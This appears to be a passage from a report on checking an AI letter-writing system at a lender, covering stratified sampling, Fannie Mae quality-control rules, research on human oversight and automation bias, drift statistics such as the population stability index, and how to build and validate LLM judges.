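The examiners found 5 bad loans in the 24 they read, or 21%, but that figure is far too high for the whole 100 because they read all of the worst loans and only one in five of the first group. To correct for this, each loan read should count for as many loans as it represents, so each loan from the first group counts five times. In general, an item's weight is 1 divided by its chance of selection, and the weights of the faulty items add up to an estimate of the total number of faults. Here the estimate is 9 bad loans in 100.

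That estimate would be valid only if the examiners had drawn the loans at random within each group. In the example they used their judgement, so nobody knows each loan's chance of being selected, and the OCC allows them to report only that they read 24 loans and found five problems. Weighting also cannot make up for a group that reviewers never sampled, and it magnifies the effect of chance. The single bad loan in the first group accounts for 5 of the estimated 9, and a second one would have raised the estimate to 14.

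With larger samples, the method works well. Suppose the lender sends 10,000 letters a month to self-employed applicants, of which 5% are faulty, and 90,000 to everyone else, of which about 0.56% are. It reads 1,000 letters from the first group and 900 from the second, all drawn at random:

| Applicants | Letters | Read | Faulty letters found | Weight | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 500 |
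| Everyone else | 90,000 | 900 | 5 | 100 | 500 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,900 | 55 | | 1,000 |

The unweighted share is 55 in 1,900, or 2.9%. The weighted estimate is 1,000 in 100,000, the correct 1%. A simple random sample of 1,900 letters would have measured the overall rate about equally well, with a margin just under half a point. But it would have found only about 19 faulty letters and included only about 190 self-employed applicants. The margin for that group would have been about 3.1 points, compared with 1.3 in the stratified sample.

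Oversampling a group can reduce the precision of the overall estimate more than it did here. If the lender had read 1,800 letters from self-employed applicants and only 100 from everyone else, each faulty letter found in the second group would have represented 900 letters, and the overall estimate would have swung widely from month to month.

### How Fannie Mae has lenders review closed loans

US mortgage lenders already combine random and targeted human review. Fannie Mae, which buys home loans from lenders, requires them to check a sample of loans after closing, when the borrower has received the money. *Beyond the Guide* (2023), Fannie Mae's handbook of advice, summarizes the purpose of these checks with the question, "Is the loan you closed the loan you thought you closed?"

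These rules apply to loan files whether or not the lender used AI. According to its *Selling Policy Communications*, Fannie Mae issued a separate governance framework for AI in April 2026 and updated it that October. The post-closing rules also cover only loans that the lender made or bought, so a reviewer following them would never check a letter refusing credit. The rules are still a useful model because they set out a complete programme of sampling, targets and checks on the reviewers.

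The current rules are in Fannie Mae's *Lender Post-Closing Quality Control Review Process* (2026). Lenders must select loans at least monthly and finish the whole cycle, including any rebuttals and the report, within 90 days of the month in which they paid out or acquired the loan. They can choose between two kinds of random sample:

- 10% of the month's loans, with a minimum of one loan.
- A statistical sample with 95% confidence, 2% precision and a "statistical statement" of six months, which is the period that the estimate covers.

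Either way, reviewers must examine the full file for each sampled loan. In its 2023 advice, Fannie Mae said that lenders making up to 3,500 loans a year generally use the 10% method, while the statistical method tends to suit larger lenders. The sample-size formula helps explain the dividing line. At 3,500 loans a year, a 10% sample is 175 loans in six months. The statistical method requires about 170, assuming that 2% of loans are defective and that "2% precision" means two percentage points either way. As volume grows, the 10% sample keeps growing while the statistical sample hardly changes.

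Neither method would suit the lender's letters. The first would require staff to read 10,000 letters a month. The second, at a failure rate of 1%, would require only 96 letters in six months, about one of them faulty. Its margin of two percentage points is too wide for a failure rate that low. Fannie Mae warned that statistical samples can be small, advised lenders to set a minimum size, and called it a "notable misstep" to dismiss results that contain only one or two defects.

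Since September 2025, Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-04)* (2025) has also required lenders to stratify, drawing separate random samples from loans they originate themselves and loans they acquire from third parties, such as brokers. It ended a policy of reviewing one loan a year from each third-party originator, regardless of how many loans the originator supplied. A lender that samples 10% of each group can pool the results to get an overall rate, but one that reviews equal numbers from groups of different sizes would need to weight the results first. Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2026-03)* (2026), binding for reviews from July 2026, exempts lenders with 100 or fewer third-party loans a year.

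The current rules require lenders to review a discretionary sample in addition to the random one. It targets loans with a higher risk of error or fraud, such as those whose borrowers miss payments soon after closing. Reviewers may check a single component of these files, such as how the lender calculated income. Since the 2026 changes, they no longer have to reverify the information by confirming it again with sources such as employers and banks, but they must still do so for most information in the random sample. Because the two samples differ in which loans they include and how thoroughly reviewers check them, a lender should not pool their defect rates.

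Only the random sample counts towards the lender's target defect rate. Under Fannie Mae's *Lender Quality Control Programs, Plans, and Processes* (2025), lenders sort defects by severity and reserve the highest level for those that made a loan ineligible for sale to Fannie Mae. They must set a target rate "as reasonably low as possible" for at least that level, compare results with it every quarter and reconsider it every year. Fannie Mae's *Quality Control Self-Assessment* (2025) says the company does not expect zero defects and wants lenders to base the target on the costs and benefits of meeting it. A loan with several defects counts once, under its most serious defect.

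Quarterly comparisons can mislead small lenders. A lender that makes 290 loans a month and reviews 10% of them checks 87 a quarter. If its true defect rate is exactly at a 2% target, it will find three or more defective loans in about one quarter out of four, and report a rate of at least 3.4%. Managers could then look for a cause when the increase was due to chance. Combining several quarters would reduce this risk but delay the response to a real deterioration.

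Many lenders hire outside firms to do the reviews. Fannie Mae's *Lender Quality Control Staffing and Outsourcing of the Quality Control Process* (2026) holds lenders fully accountable for the firms' work. Each month, the lender's own staff must recheck at least 10% of the files that the firm reviewed after closing. The recheck must include both files that the firm passed and files in which it found defects, and the lender must report how often the two sets of reviewers agreed.

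Including the passed files gives the lender a chance of finding defects the firm missed, but 10% of a small sample is too few files to make that likely. Suppose the firm reads 76 files in a month, finds three of the four defective ones and passes the other 73. The lender rechecks eight files: the three with reported defects and five drawn at random from the 73. It has about a 7% chance of rechecking the defective file that the firm passed. In most months the report would show complete agreement, even though the missed defect was among the 68 passed files that the lender did not recheck.

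## How well do people catch an AI system's errors?

The sample sizes in the last section assume that a reviewer who opens a faulty letter will fail it. Experiments suggest that people who work with an AI system often accept its mistakes and also reject some of its good advice. Most of these experiments test people who decide cases with a system's help, not people who check finished letters against a record, but they still show several ways reviewers can go wrong.

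### The Joint Research Centre experiment

In 2024, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI system (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The team, based mainly at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, set up a small job market and a small loan market with real money.

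First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. They spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, which represented productivity at work. They also played a trust game, which represented repaying a loan. Each borrower received a stake worth €4.30, tripled it through an investment and could return any amount of the total.

The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well at each task. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they graded men well above women and Germans somewhat above Italians.

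Finally, 1,411 professionals, half from banking and half from human resources, each chose between two applicants 12 times. Some had no AI advice, and the others saw an AI's grade for each applicant and for each characteristic behind that grade. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Each professional's pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

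| AI advice | Professionals | Choices by gender | Choices by nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 460 | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair | 474 | Favoured neither | No reduction in bias |
| Generic | 477 | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, and they followed neither closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI's advice, but those who had it earned no more than those who didn't.

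Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. The low rate of agreement supports this, as does the finding that people's own preferences about gender and nationality affected their choices equally in all three groups. But the grades still had some influence. The professionals ignored much of the generic AI's advice, yet their choices shifted from favouring women to favouring men. The paper's introduction also describes both problems as relevant.

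The experiment does not show how often people notice errors, because nobody asked the professionals to look for any and the generic models were discriminatory but no less accurate. In the banking task, the generic model classified 91.7% of applicants correctly and the fair one 84.5%, although the team did not test either model on a separate set of applicants. A professional paid according to repayments had a financial reason to follow the generic model.

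The task was also simpler than real lending. Participants chose between pairs of strangers described by six characteristics, for small sums. The 13 who took part in follow-up sessions found the set-up relevant to their work but questioned the choice of characteristics and the format of the advice. They also said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness.

The result suggests that the lender should not rely on loan officers to remove bias from a scoring system. It is weaker evidence about whether a reviewer would notice a false reason in a refusal letter, because the reviewer can check the letter against the scoring record, which shows the correct reason.

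### Why reviewers miss faults

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. People fail to act because the software raised no alarm (an error of omission), or they follow its advice despite evidence against it (an error of commission). One of the lender's reviewers might skim a faulty letter because an automated check had passed it, or fail a sound letter because the check had flagged it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which people doing a flight task followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves. They also cross-checked less when the automation was present. The book also cites evidence that dermatologists became less accurate after seeing a wrong answer from an AI system, so expertise does not fully protect people from this effect.

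Language models make this harder because they can state a false reason as fluently as a true one. The evaluators described earlier, who judged AI answers by length and number of references, had little other evidence to use. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging the output of an AI system that was usually but not always right, and concludes that it is not easy to help them meaningfully. People have good reason to trust a system that is right most of the time, which makes its errors harder to spot.

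Attention also fades during long, monotonous checking. Norman Mackworth showed this in the 1940s, in research prompted by the lapses of wartime radar operators. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps, and had to respond whenever it made a double jump. They missed a larger share of the double jumps after the first half-hour than during it.

Some evidence of fatigue also comes from lending. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied loan officers in China who could change an AI system's recommendations. The officers' changes added less value during peak hours and on working days around national holidays. These periods may differ in ways other than fatigue, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment would provide, but it comes from experienced staff doing their normal work.

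People also miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools, a task similar to baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. When tools were rare, the volunteers learned to expect none and stopped searching too soon.

The lender's reviewers work under similar conditions. With a 1% failure rate and five minutes per letter, each reviewer would see about one faulty letter per working day. If the lender improved its system so that only 1 letter in 1,000 was faulty, each reviewer would see one about every two weeks. Improving a system could therefore make its remaining faults harder for people to catch. Comparing a letter with a record differs from searching an image, so the size of the effect could be quite different, and the lender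 would need to measure it.

Suppose the lender's reviewers do miss 30% of faulty letters. A random sample of 1,500 letters contains about 15 faulty ones, of which they would catch 10 or 11, so the lender would report a failure rate of 0.7% instead of 1%. If they also wrongly fail 1% of the sound letters, that adds about 15 false failures and raises the reported rate to 1.7%. A second reader could correct most of the false failures by rereading the 25 or so failed letters, but would have to reread the other 1,475 to find the four or five faulty letters that the reviewers missed.

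### Green's argument against oversight policies

Governments often require a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, sorted 41 policy documents from around the world by the type of oversight they require. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 require that staff keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

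Green argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies expect. An organization can easily satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve everything. Letting people decide whether to follow the system does not help if they decide badly. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged three times as many matches to be correct as actually were. American judges, by contrast, often overrule algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant before trial, and have tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

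Policies that call for meaningful human involvement usually expect the overseer to understand the algorithm and weigh its advice against other factors. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust an algorithm more even when it was wrong, and others in which people who could see how a model worked became worse at detecting its errors. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Green also points out that organisations adopt algorithms because the algorithms predict better than staff, and then ask the same staff to spot bad predictions.

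He also concludes from this that oversight policies can make flawed systems look acceptable. Officials who would not trust an algorithm on its own approve it because a person will check it, although the person may add little protection. If something goes wrong, that person gets the blame. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the technology companies blamed the investigators, even though the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

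Green wants agencies to justify in writing their use of an algorithm and to give evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the case, and agencies could not use the system without approval. He does not want governments to let the algorithm decide alone.

One reply is that the evidence on human judgement is more mixed than this suggests. Green himself cites a study of a child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Much of his other evidence concerns policing and criminal justice, where the person often has little information that the algorithm lacks and learns slowly, if ever, whether a decision was right. Several of the lending studies below have better results.

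Others value human oversight for reasons besides accuracy. An applicant with unusual circumstances can explain them to someone, and a named person can answer for the decision, though Green's complaint about scapegoats applies to this second benefit.

Policymakers can also define oversight by its results. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls human oversight effective only if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". This answers Green's objection that policies never say what counts as meaningful, but an organisation can show that it meets the definition only by measuring outcomes with and without the human overseer. Green wants similar evidence before a system goes into use.

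His argument applies only to people who judge a case when the algorithm produces its decision, not to those who read a sample afterwards. Both may have the same weaknesses, but a reviewer who catches 70% of faulty letters can still tell the lender roughly how well its system is working, as long as the lender knows the catch rate. An approver who catches 70% lets the other 30% reach applicants.

### When human judgement improves lending decisions

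Algorithms can outperform loan staff when each works alone. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on car loans in which loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than loans underwritten by people. The two performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse on risky and complex ones. This casts some doubt on the common practice of sending the hardest cases to staff, though people in the experiment underwrote loans themselves and did not check the algorithm's work.

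Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested whether people can improve on an algorithm's recommendations. They worked with a company that supplies credit scores to businesses that let customers pay later. Its software recommended a credit limit for each customer. For a randomly chosen half of 428 lenders, the researchers added a slider that let staff raise or lower the limit, and asked the staff to use their "expertise and private information".

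Over the next two months, payment defaults fell by 13% more among lenders with the slider than among those without it. Nearly all of the gain came from customers that were private companies with no social media accounts. The extra discretion made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private ones with such accounts. Staff probably had information about obscure customers that was not available to the model. For example, one lender's notes recorded a customer's promise to pay in return for generous terms.

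Discretion made payment performance worse where several lenders competed for the same customer. Lenders with the slider also saw a larger rise in orders, so staff may have accepted more risk in return for sales. The published version, *Machine plus man* (2020), also reports lower credit risk and higher orders. But two months is a short time to judge credit, and the researchers did not preregister their comparisons between customer types. Costello also sat on the scoring company's advisory board. Lenders in both groups could already depart from the recommendations to some degree, so the experiment tests the effect of added discretion and does not isolate the effect of having a person involved at all.

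Chen and colleagues looked more closely at when staff help, studying a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company relied on loan officers until 2020, switched to fully automated decisions in 2021, and brought officers back in mid-2023. An AI system now recommends whether to lend, how much and on what terms. An officer then interviews the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

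The researchers compared the profit on 18,490 approved loans with an estimate of what each would have earned on the AI's terms. On average, the officers' changes increased profit by 0.209% of the amount lent, but they reduced the value of about 43% of the loans. The officers did better when they recorded information the AI lacked, such as family support or the reason for a lawsuit. They did worse when they came from the same town as the borrower or had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, which put them under pressure to approve more. They also did worse on complicated cases and when they asked for data the AI had already processed, which the researchers treat as signs of algorithm aversion.

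The main calculation assumes that borrowers would have defaulted equally often on the AI's terms, which nobody can observe. The data also leave out rejected applications. The officers offered larger loans than the AI recommended, and loan size accounts for most of the difference in profit, so the small average gain is weak evidence that the officers were catching errors.

In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) report a field experiment in which human evaluators and algorithms made better decisions on loan applications together than either made alone. Lu said in an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the improvement came from a fairly small number of corrections. Results got worse when evaluators disagreed with the algorithm too often. Working together mainly reduced wrongful rejections, without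 significantly increasing risky approvals.

*The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a report by the Berlin research institute HIIG, gives an example of such a correction from interviews with staff who handle credit applications in Germany. An adviser recalled parents on parental leave who seemed to have no chance of a mortgage. A colleague understood that their income was temporarily unusual and told the adviser to process the case manually. HIIG did not measure whether such exceptions turn out well. Most of the systems it describes follow fixed rules and do not learn from data, and some employees did not know which kind they were using.

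In several of these studies, people helped because they had information the model lacked. But the lender's reviewers read finished letters and usually have the same file as the software, so this evidence gives little reason to expect them to find more false explanations than a good automated check would. The evidence better supports letting a loan officer speak to an applicant whose circumstances don't fit the form.

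### What can make reviewers better

The experiment with invented criminal cases, described earlier, supported having people make their own judgment before they see the algorithm's answer. Green, though sceptical, cites two more experiments in which similar measures improved joint decisions.

The evidence on explanations conflicts. Green's sources found that explanations encourage misplaced trust. In Wang, Zhang and Lu's experiment, evaluators who saw the algorithm's reasons did not disagree with it much more often, but their disagreements were better targeted. *1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) reports a field experiment at an Asian microloan company in which evaluators made better decisions, with less gender bias, when they had both the machine's explanation and a large amount of information about the applicant.

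These findings may differ because explanations help people who can check them against something. In the loan experiment, evaluators did best when they noticed that the algorithm's reasons contradicted one another. An explanation that merely sounds sensible gives them nothing to test. But Lu and Zhang worked on both of the favourable experiments, so a separate team still needs to repeat the result. At the lender, a reviewer could see the automated check's reasons next to the scoring record after recording a first mark.

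In an experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explanations let professionals see that a generic AI was marking applicants down for being women, but their choices still shifted against women. The professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends both, but the experiment varied only the AI, so it can't show whether either would have worked.

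In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compare two ways to handle a model's uncertain predictions. The software can withhold the prediction and leave the person to decide unaided, or show it with a yellow warning flag. They argue that flags carry less legal risk under UK law, but they do not know whether flags lead to better decisions. Models tend to be less certain about groups with little credit history, so either method may repeatedly single out the same applicants. Flagging uncertain predictions also does not help people catch errors in predictions the model is confident about.

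Some agencies make staff justify each override in writing and get a supervisor's approval. Green lists this among the measures researchers should evaluate. The requirement might discourage careless overrides, but it could also discourage justified ones if agreeing with the machine takes no extra work. The lender could avoid this by asking reviewers to give a short reason whether they pass or fail a letter.

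Incentives have mixed effects. In July 2024, the Chinese lender began to judge its officers on the quality of the loans they approved as well as the number. Afterwards, they made better use of private information, and their decisions suffered less from personal ties and approval targets but more from fatigue and algorithm aversion. The company changed the rules for everyone at once, so other events that year may explain part of the difference.

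The evidence on how much time reviewers need is less direct. The poorer results in peak hours suggest that workload matters, but Chen and colleagues did not assign officers more or less time at random. The lender could test this by randomly assigning reviewers different daily quotas, giving them the same letters, and comparing how many known faults they find.

Planting faults in the queue can both measure and improve reviewers' performance. In later image-search experiments, published in 2007, Wolfe's team found that people missed fewer rare targets when short bursts of practice interrupted the search. Targets were common in these bursts, and people learned at once whether they had been right. Several other methods failed to reduce misses. The lender could similarly start each session with a few letters, many of them faulty, and show reviewers the correct marks.

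The lender can also use the hidden test letters described earlier to estimate what share of faults reviewers catch, but it needs many of them for a precise estimate. If reviewers catch 14 out of 20 planted faults, their estimated sensitivity is 70%, with a 95% range from 48% to 85%. If they catch 70 out of 100, the range narrows to between 60% and 78%. A lender that reads 1,500 letters a month might therefore plant 20 a month and combine five months' results.

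Planting all 100 in one month would raise the share of faulty letters in the queue from 1% to about 7%. That might keep reviewers more alert, but the measured sensitivity would then apply only while the planted letters were there. If the lender stopped planting them, its reviewers could go back to missing more of the real faults, and their marks would not show the change.

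## What can automated evaluation check, and how accurate is it?

Software can check all 100,000 of the lender's letters without the decline in attention that human reviewers show after half an hour. But each kind of check finds only some faults. Fixed rules catch only the faults that someone anticipated. Drift statistics show that something has changed across thousands of cases, but don't identify which letters are bad. Trained classifiers and LLM judges can assess free text, but they also make mistakes, which the lender has to measure.

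### Fixed rules

A rule can check whether the reasons in a letter match the decision record. Suppose the scoring system stores the four factors that counted most against each applicant as codes, such as D1 for "debts too high relative to income". The lender could have the letter-writing model list the codes it used alongside the text. A short program can then fail any letter that lists a code outside those four.

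The lender doesn't need people to label hundreds of letters before trusting a rule. *AI Evals* recommends testing every condition with examples that should pass and examples that should fail, plus any important edge cases found in review.

Rules are unreliable when wording varies. If the model lists D1 correctly but wrongly writes that the applicant's credit history is too short, a rule that compares only codes would pass the letter. A rule that searches for set phrases can fail a correct letter. For example, the record might read "revolving utilisation 92%" and the letter "you are using most of the credit available on your cards", which is right but has no keyword in common with the record.

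A lender needs to store the model's output separately from the generated text to check one against the other. *CredWise* (2026) describes a prototype for assessing credit risk that uses SHAP, a method that splits a model's output for one applicant into a base value plus an amount for each input. The prototype stores these amounts separately from the generated summary, so that nobody mistakes the summary for the model's output. A rule also assumes that the record is correct. If a credit bureau has sent the wrong person's debts, the letter can match the record perfectly and still be wrong about the applicant.

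### The population stability index

Banks commonly track drift with the population stability index (PSI). It compares the share of applicants in each score band today with the share when the bank built its model:

PSI = Σ (a − e) · ln(a / e)

Here e is the expected share of applicants in a band, a is the actual share, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the lender expected 25% of applicants in its low band, 50% in the middle and 25% in the high band, and this month's shares are 35%, 45% and 20%:

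| Score band | Expected (e) | Actual (a) | a − e | ln(a / e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.336 | 0.034 |
| Middle | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.105 | 0.005 |
| High | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | 0.050 |

The two factors in each row always have the same sign, so no product is negative and changes in different bands cannot cancel out.

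The usual thresholds come from a 1994 book by Edward Lewis. Below 0.10, a lender doesn't need to do anything. Between 0.10 and 0.25 it should investigate, and above 0.25 it may have to rebuild the model. By these thresholds, the lender with a score of 0.05 doesn't need to act, even though 10,000 more applicants a month are landing in the lowest band, where it probably refuses most people.

Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, criticise these thresholds for ignoring sample size. In their simulations with ten bands and 50 borrowers, the index reached 0.25 about 24% of the time when the population had not changed. With 500 borrowers and a moderate real shift, it almost never reached 0.25. The second result is expected, because the true value of the index for that shift was 0.1, but it shows that a bank waiting for 0.25 will miss moderate shifts.

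Under the method of Potgieter and colleagues, the bank decides the largest shift it can tolerate in any one band, then tests whether the real shift is larger, allowing for chance. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the lender's ten-point rise in the low band would set off an alarm. Very small bands cause a separate problem because the index becomes infinite when a category appears in one population but not the other, according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023).

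### Why drift and error can come apart

A model's inputs can change a great deal without reducing its accuracy. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the simplest case, in which the input that changes is random noise. A drift test will detect the change, but the model should perform as well as before.

*CredWise* gives a real example from lending, using a model trained on loans made between 2007 and 2016. The PSI for one input, the share of available revolving credit that borrowers were using, rose from 0.10 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2018, well past the threshold for rebuilding. Yet the model ranked borrowers equally well in both years, with a 71% chance of scoring a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. F1 fell from 0.46 to 0.37, but partly because the proportion of defaulters changed.

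Accuracy can also fall sharply without any drift in the inputs. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes feature drift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome. If a large local employer is about to close, next month's applicants may have the same incomes and debts as last month's but be far more likely to default. The PSI would be zero, and the lender would learn of the problem from unpaid loans, months after making them. Errors in its letters could be even harder to notice, because a new version of the letter-writing model can start giving false reasons without any change in the applicants.

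Statistics on a model's outputs can also mislead, by making a system seem to improve while its accuracy falls. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tracked GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, through conversations of 100 turns. Accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns to 8% in the last twenty, while a score for the stability of its answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

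Even measures based on real outcomes can disagree. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) examined a model that still ranked borrowers well although its predicted probabilities had stopped matching the outcomes. A lender that used those probabilities to set interest rates would set them wrongly, and a dashboard that showed only ranking quality would not show the problem.

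When a drift alarm goes off, the lender has to find out whether its applicants have changed or its data are faulty. Leest and colleagues illustrate this with a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If subscribers really are listening less, more of them are about to cancel. But a database fault that sets half the listening counts to zero causes a similar drop on the dashboard, even though subscribers' plans haven't changed.

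Some methods estimate a model's current accuracy without waiting for outcomes, but they have to assume one cause or the other. In the music example, a method that assumes the population has changed misestimated F1 by 0.01 when listeners' behaviour had changed. After the database fault, its error was 0.16, compared with 0.09 from assuming nothing had happened. The lender would often do better to have people read a fresh random sample of letters.

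### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from labelled examples. The lender could train one on past letters that reviewers passed or failed, and it would then estimate the probability that each new letter is faulty. The lender chooses the probability above which a letter is flagged. A lower cut-off catches more faults but raises more false alarms.

Such a classifier detects faults that resemble those in its training examples, but may miss new kinds. Training data are also hard to collect when faults are rare. If 1% of letters are faulty, reviewers would have to read about 50,000 randomly sampled letters to find 500 faulty ones.

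Some newer classifiers, called "decision models", need no training by the user. They take a written question and a document, and return a probability for each permitted answer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested two of them, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, against fast, lower-priced LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Every judge received the same criteria and 5,003 items from seven public benchmarks with human marks.

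The decision models compared well with the LLM judges at a small fraction of the cost. When the LLM judges marked one criterion at a time, Jev was significantly more accurate than they were in four of 27 comparisons and significantly less accurate in another four. The Decider was significantly more accurate in eight and significantly less accurate in five. Some of the remaining comparisons showed that the models and judges were similarly accurate, while others had too little data to tell.

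Results depended heavily on the task. On yes-or-no questions about chemistry answers, Jev matched the human mark 81% of the time and the LLM judges 76% to 79%. On language learners' essays, which people had graded on several levels, Jev matched the human grade only 13% of the time and the Decider 47%. Decision models give no reasons, so a reviewer who receives a flagged letter has to work out what might be wrong with it.

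### Building an LLM judge

Unlike a fixed rule, an LLM judge can compare the meaning of a letter with the record. The lender starts with one criterion because, according to *AI Evals*, the most common mistake is to ask a single judge to catch too many kinds of error. The lender might ask the judge, "Does the letter give any reason that is not among the four main factors in the scoring record?" It would need a separate judge to check whether the language is clear.

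Next, the lender decides what evidence to give the judge. Like a human reviewer, it needs the four factors as well as the letter. It probably does not need the whole case file, since irrelevant material can make a judge less accurate. *AI Evals* suggests removing one piece of evidence at a time and checking whether the judge's agreement with human labels gets worse.

The prompt states the criterion, defines a pass and a fail, and includes a few letters that an expert has marked. Some of these should be borderline, such as a letter that gives low income as the reason when the recorded reason is income relative to debt. The judge returns a pass or a fail with a short explanation. If the explanation has to quote the offending sentence, a reviewer can check it quickly.

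The same judge may give different verdicts on the same letter. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, note that verdicts vary more for subjective questions than for factual ones. Their method repeats the question most often where the scores vary most. In their tests, it needed almost half as many queries as the closest practical alternatives to reach the same worst-case error. Repeating the question reduces random error but doesn't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

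### Validating the judge

Before relying on the judge, the lender compares its verdicts with an expert's. *AI Evals* recommends labelling 100 to 200 examples for each type of failure and splitting them three ways:

- 10% to 20% supply examples for the prompt.
- 40% to 45% form a development set, which the lender uses repeatedly to find disagreements and improve the prompt.
- The remaining 40% to 45% form a test set, which the lender leaves alone until it has stopped making changes.

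The test set has to stay separate because every change to the prompt fits the judge more closely to the development letters. After 20 rounds of changes, the judge may do very well on those letters and poorly on new ones.

The guide suggests including 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 failures in the test set where possible. Suppose the lender has 50 of each, and the judge flags 45 of the faulty letters and passes 48 of the sound ones. Its sensitivity is then 90% (95% range: 79% to 96%) and its specificity is 96% (95% range: 87% to 99%). With 99,000 sound letters a month, that specificity range means the judge could raise from about 1,100 to 13,300 false alarms.

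The lender can measure specificity more precisely with almost no extra work, because people have already marked its monthly random sample of 1,500 letters, about 1,485 of which are sound. If the judge passes 95% of those sound letters, the range for specificity narrows to 93.8% to 96%, or about 4,000 to 6,200 false alarms.

Sensitivity is harder to measure because the same sample contains only about 15 faulty letters. The lender could add faulty letters found through complaints and targeted reviews, but their faults may be more obvious than the ones nobody noticed, which would overstate the judge's sensitivity. Pooling the faulty letters from several months of random samples takes longer but gives a fairer test.

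Validation applies only to the system the lender tested. If the judge's model or prompt changes, the lender can run the new judge on the old test letters, as long as nobody has used them to tune it. If the letter-writing model changes, the old letters no longer represent what applicants receive, so an expert has to label new ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, likewise advise measuring errors separately for each pairing of a judge with a model it grades.

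The lender could run the judge on the same few hundred labelled letters each week to catch changes that the provider has not announced. Because the letters stay the same, a change in the verdicts means the judge has changed.

### How closely judges agree with people

Agreement can vary widely between criteria, even with one judge and one set of documents. For *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026), Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues collected 200 text conversations in which one person describes a problem and another offers support. Three experts, a group of crowdworkers and three language models rated the supportive replies on 21 dimensions from four existing or new rating schemes. Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications*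 (2026) describes the models as almost as good as the experts.

The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that counts small disagreements less than large ones. Kappa between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts' median rating ranged from 0.17 for "Dismissing Emotions" to 0.86 for "Encouraging Elaboration", with a median of 0.60. The median was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.33 between crowdworkers and experts.

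The model and the experts mostly found the same dimensions difficult. A reply that encourages elaboration usually contains a question, which is easy to spot, while judging whether a reply dismisses someone's feelings takes more interpretation. But difficulty does not fully explain the model's score of 0.17 on "Dismissing Emotions", because pairs of experts scored between 0.35 and 0.51.

The medians don't justify concluding that the model did slightly better than an expert. Kumar and colleagues compared the model with the median of three experts, which is steadier than any one expert's rating, but compared experts with each other one at a time. The model's advantage over crowdworkers is more convincing, since crowdworkers' ratings were also compared with the experts' median.

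Rao and Callison-Burch also measured how often one human rater matched the average of the others. The table shows this next to the accuracy of the automated judges, on the six sets of material where several people had rated each item:

| Material | One human rater | LLM judges | Decision models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language learners' essays | 51% | 14–30% | 13–51% |
| Single turns in a dialogue | 64% | 58–61% | 48–67% |
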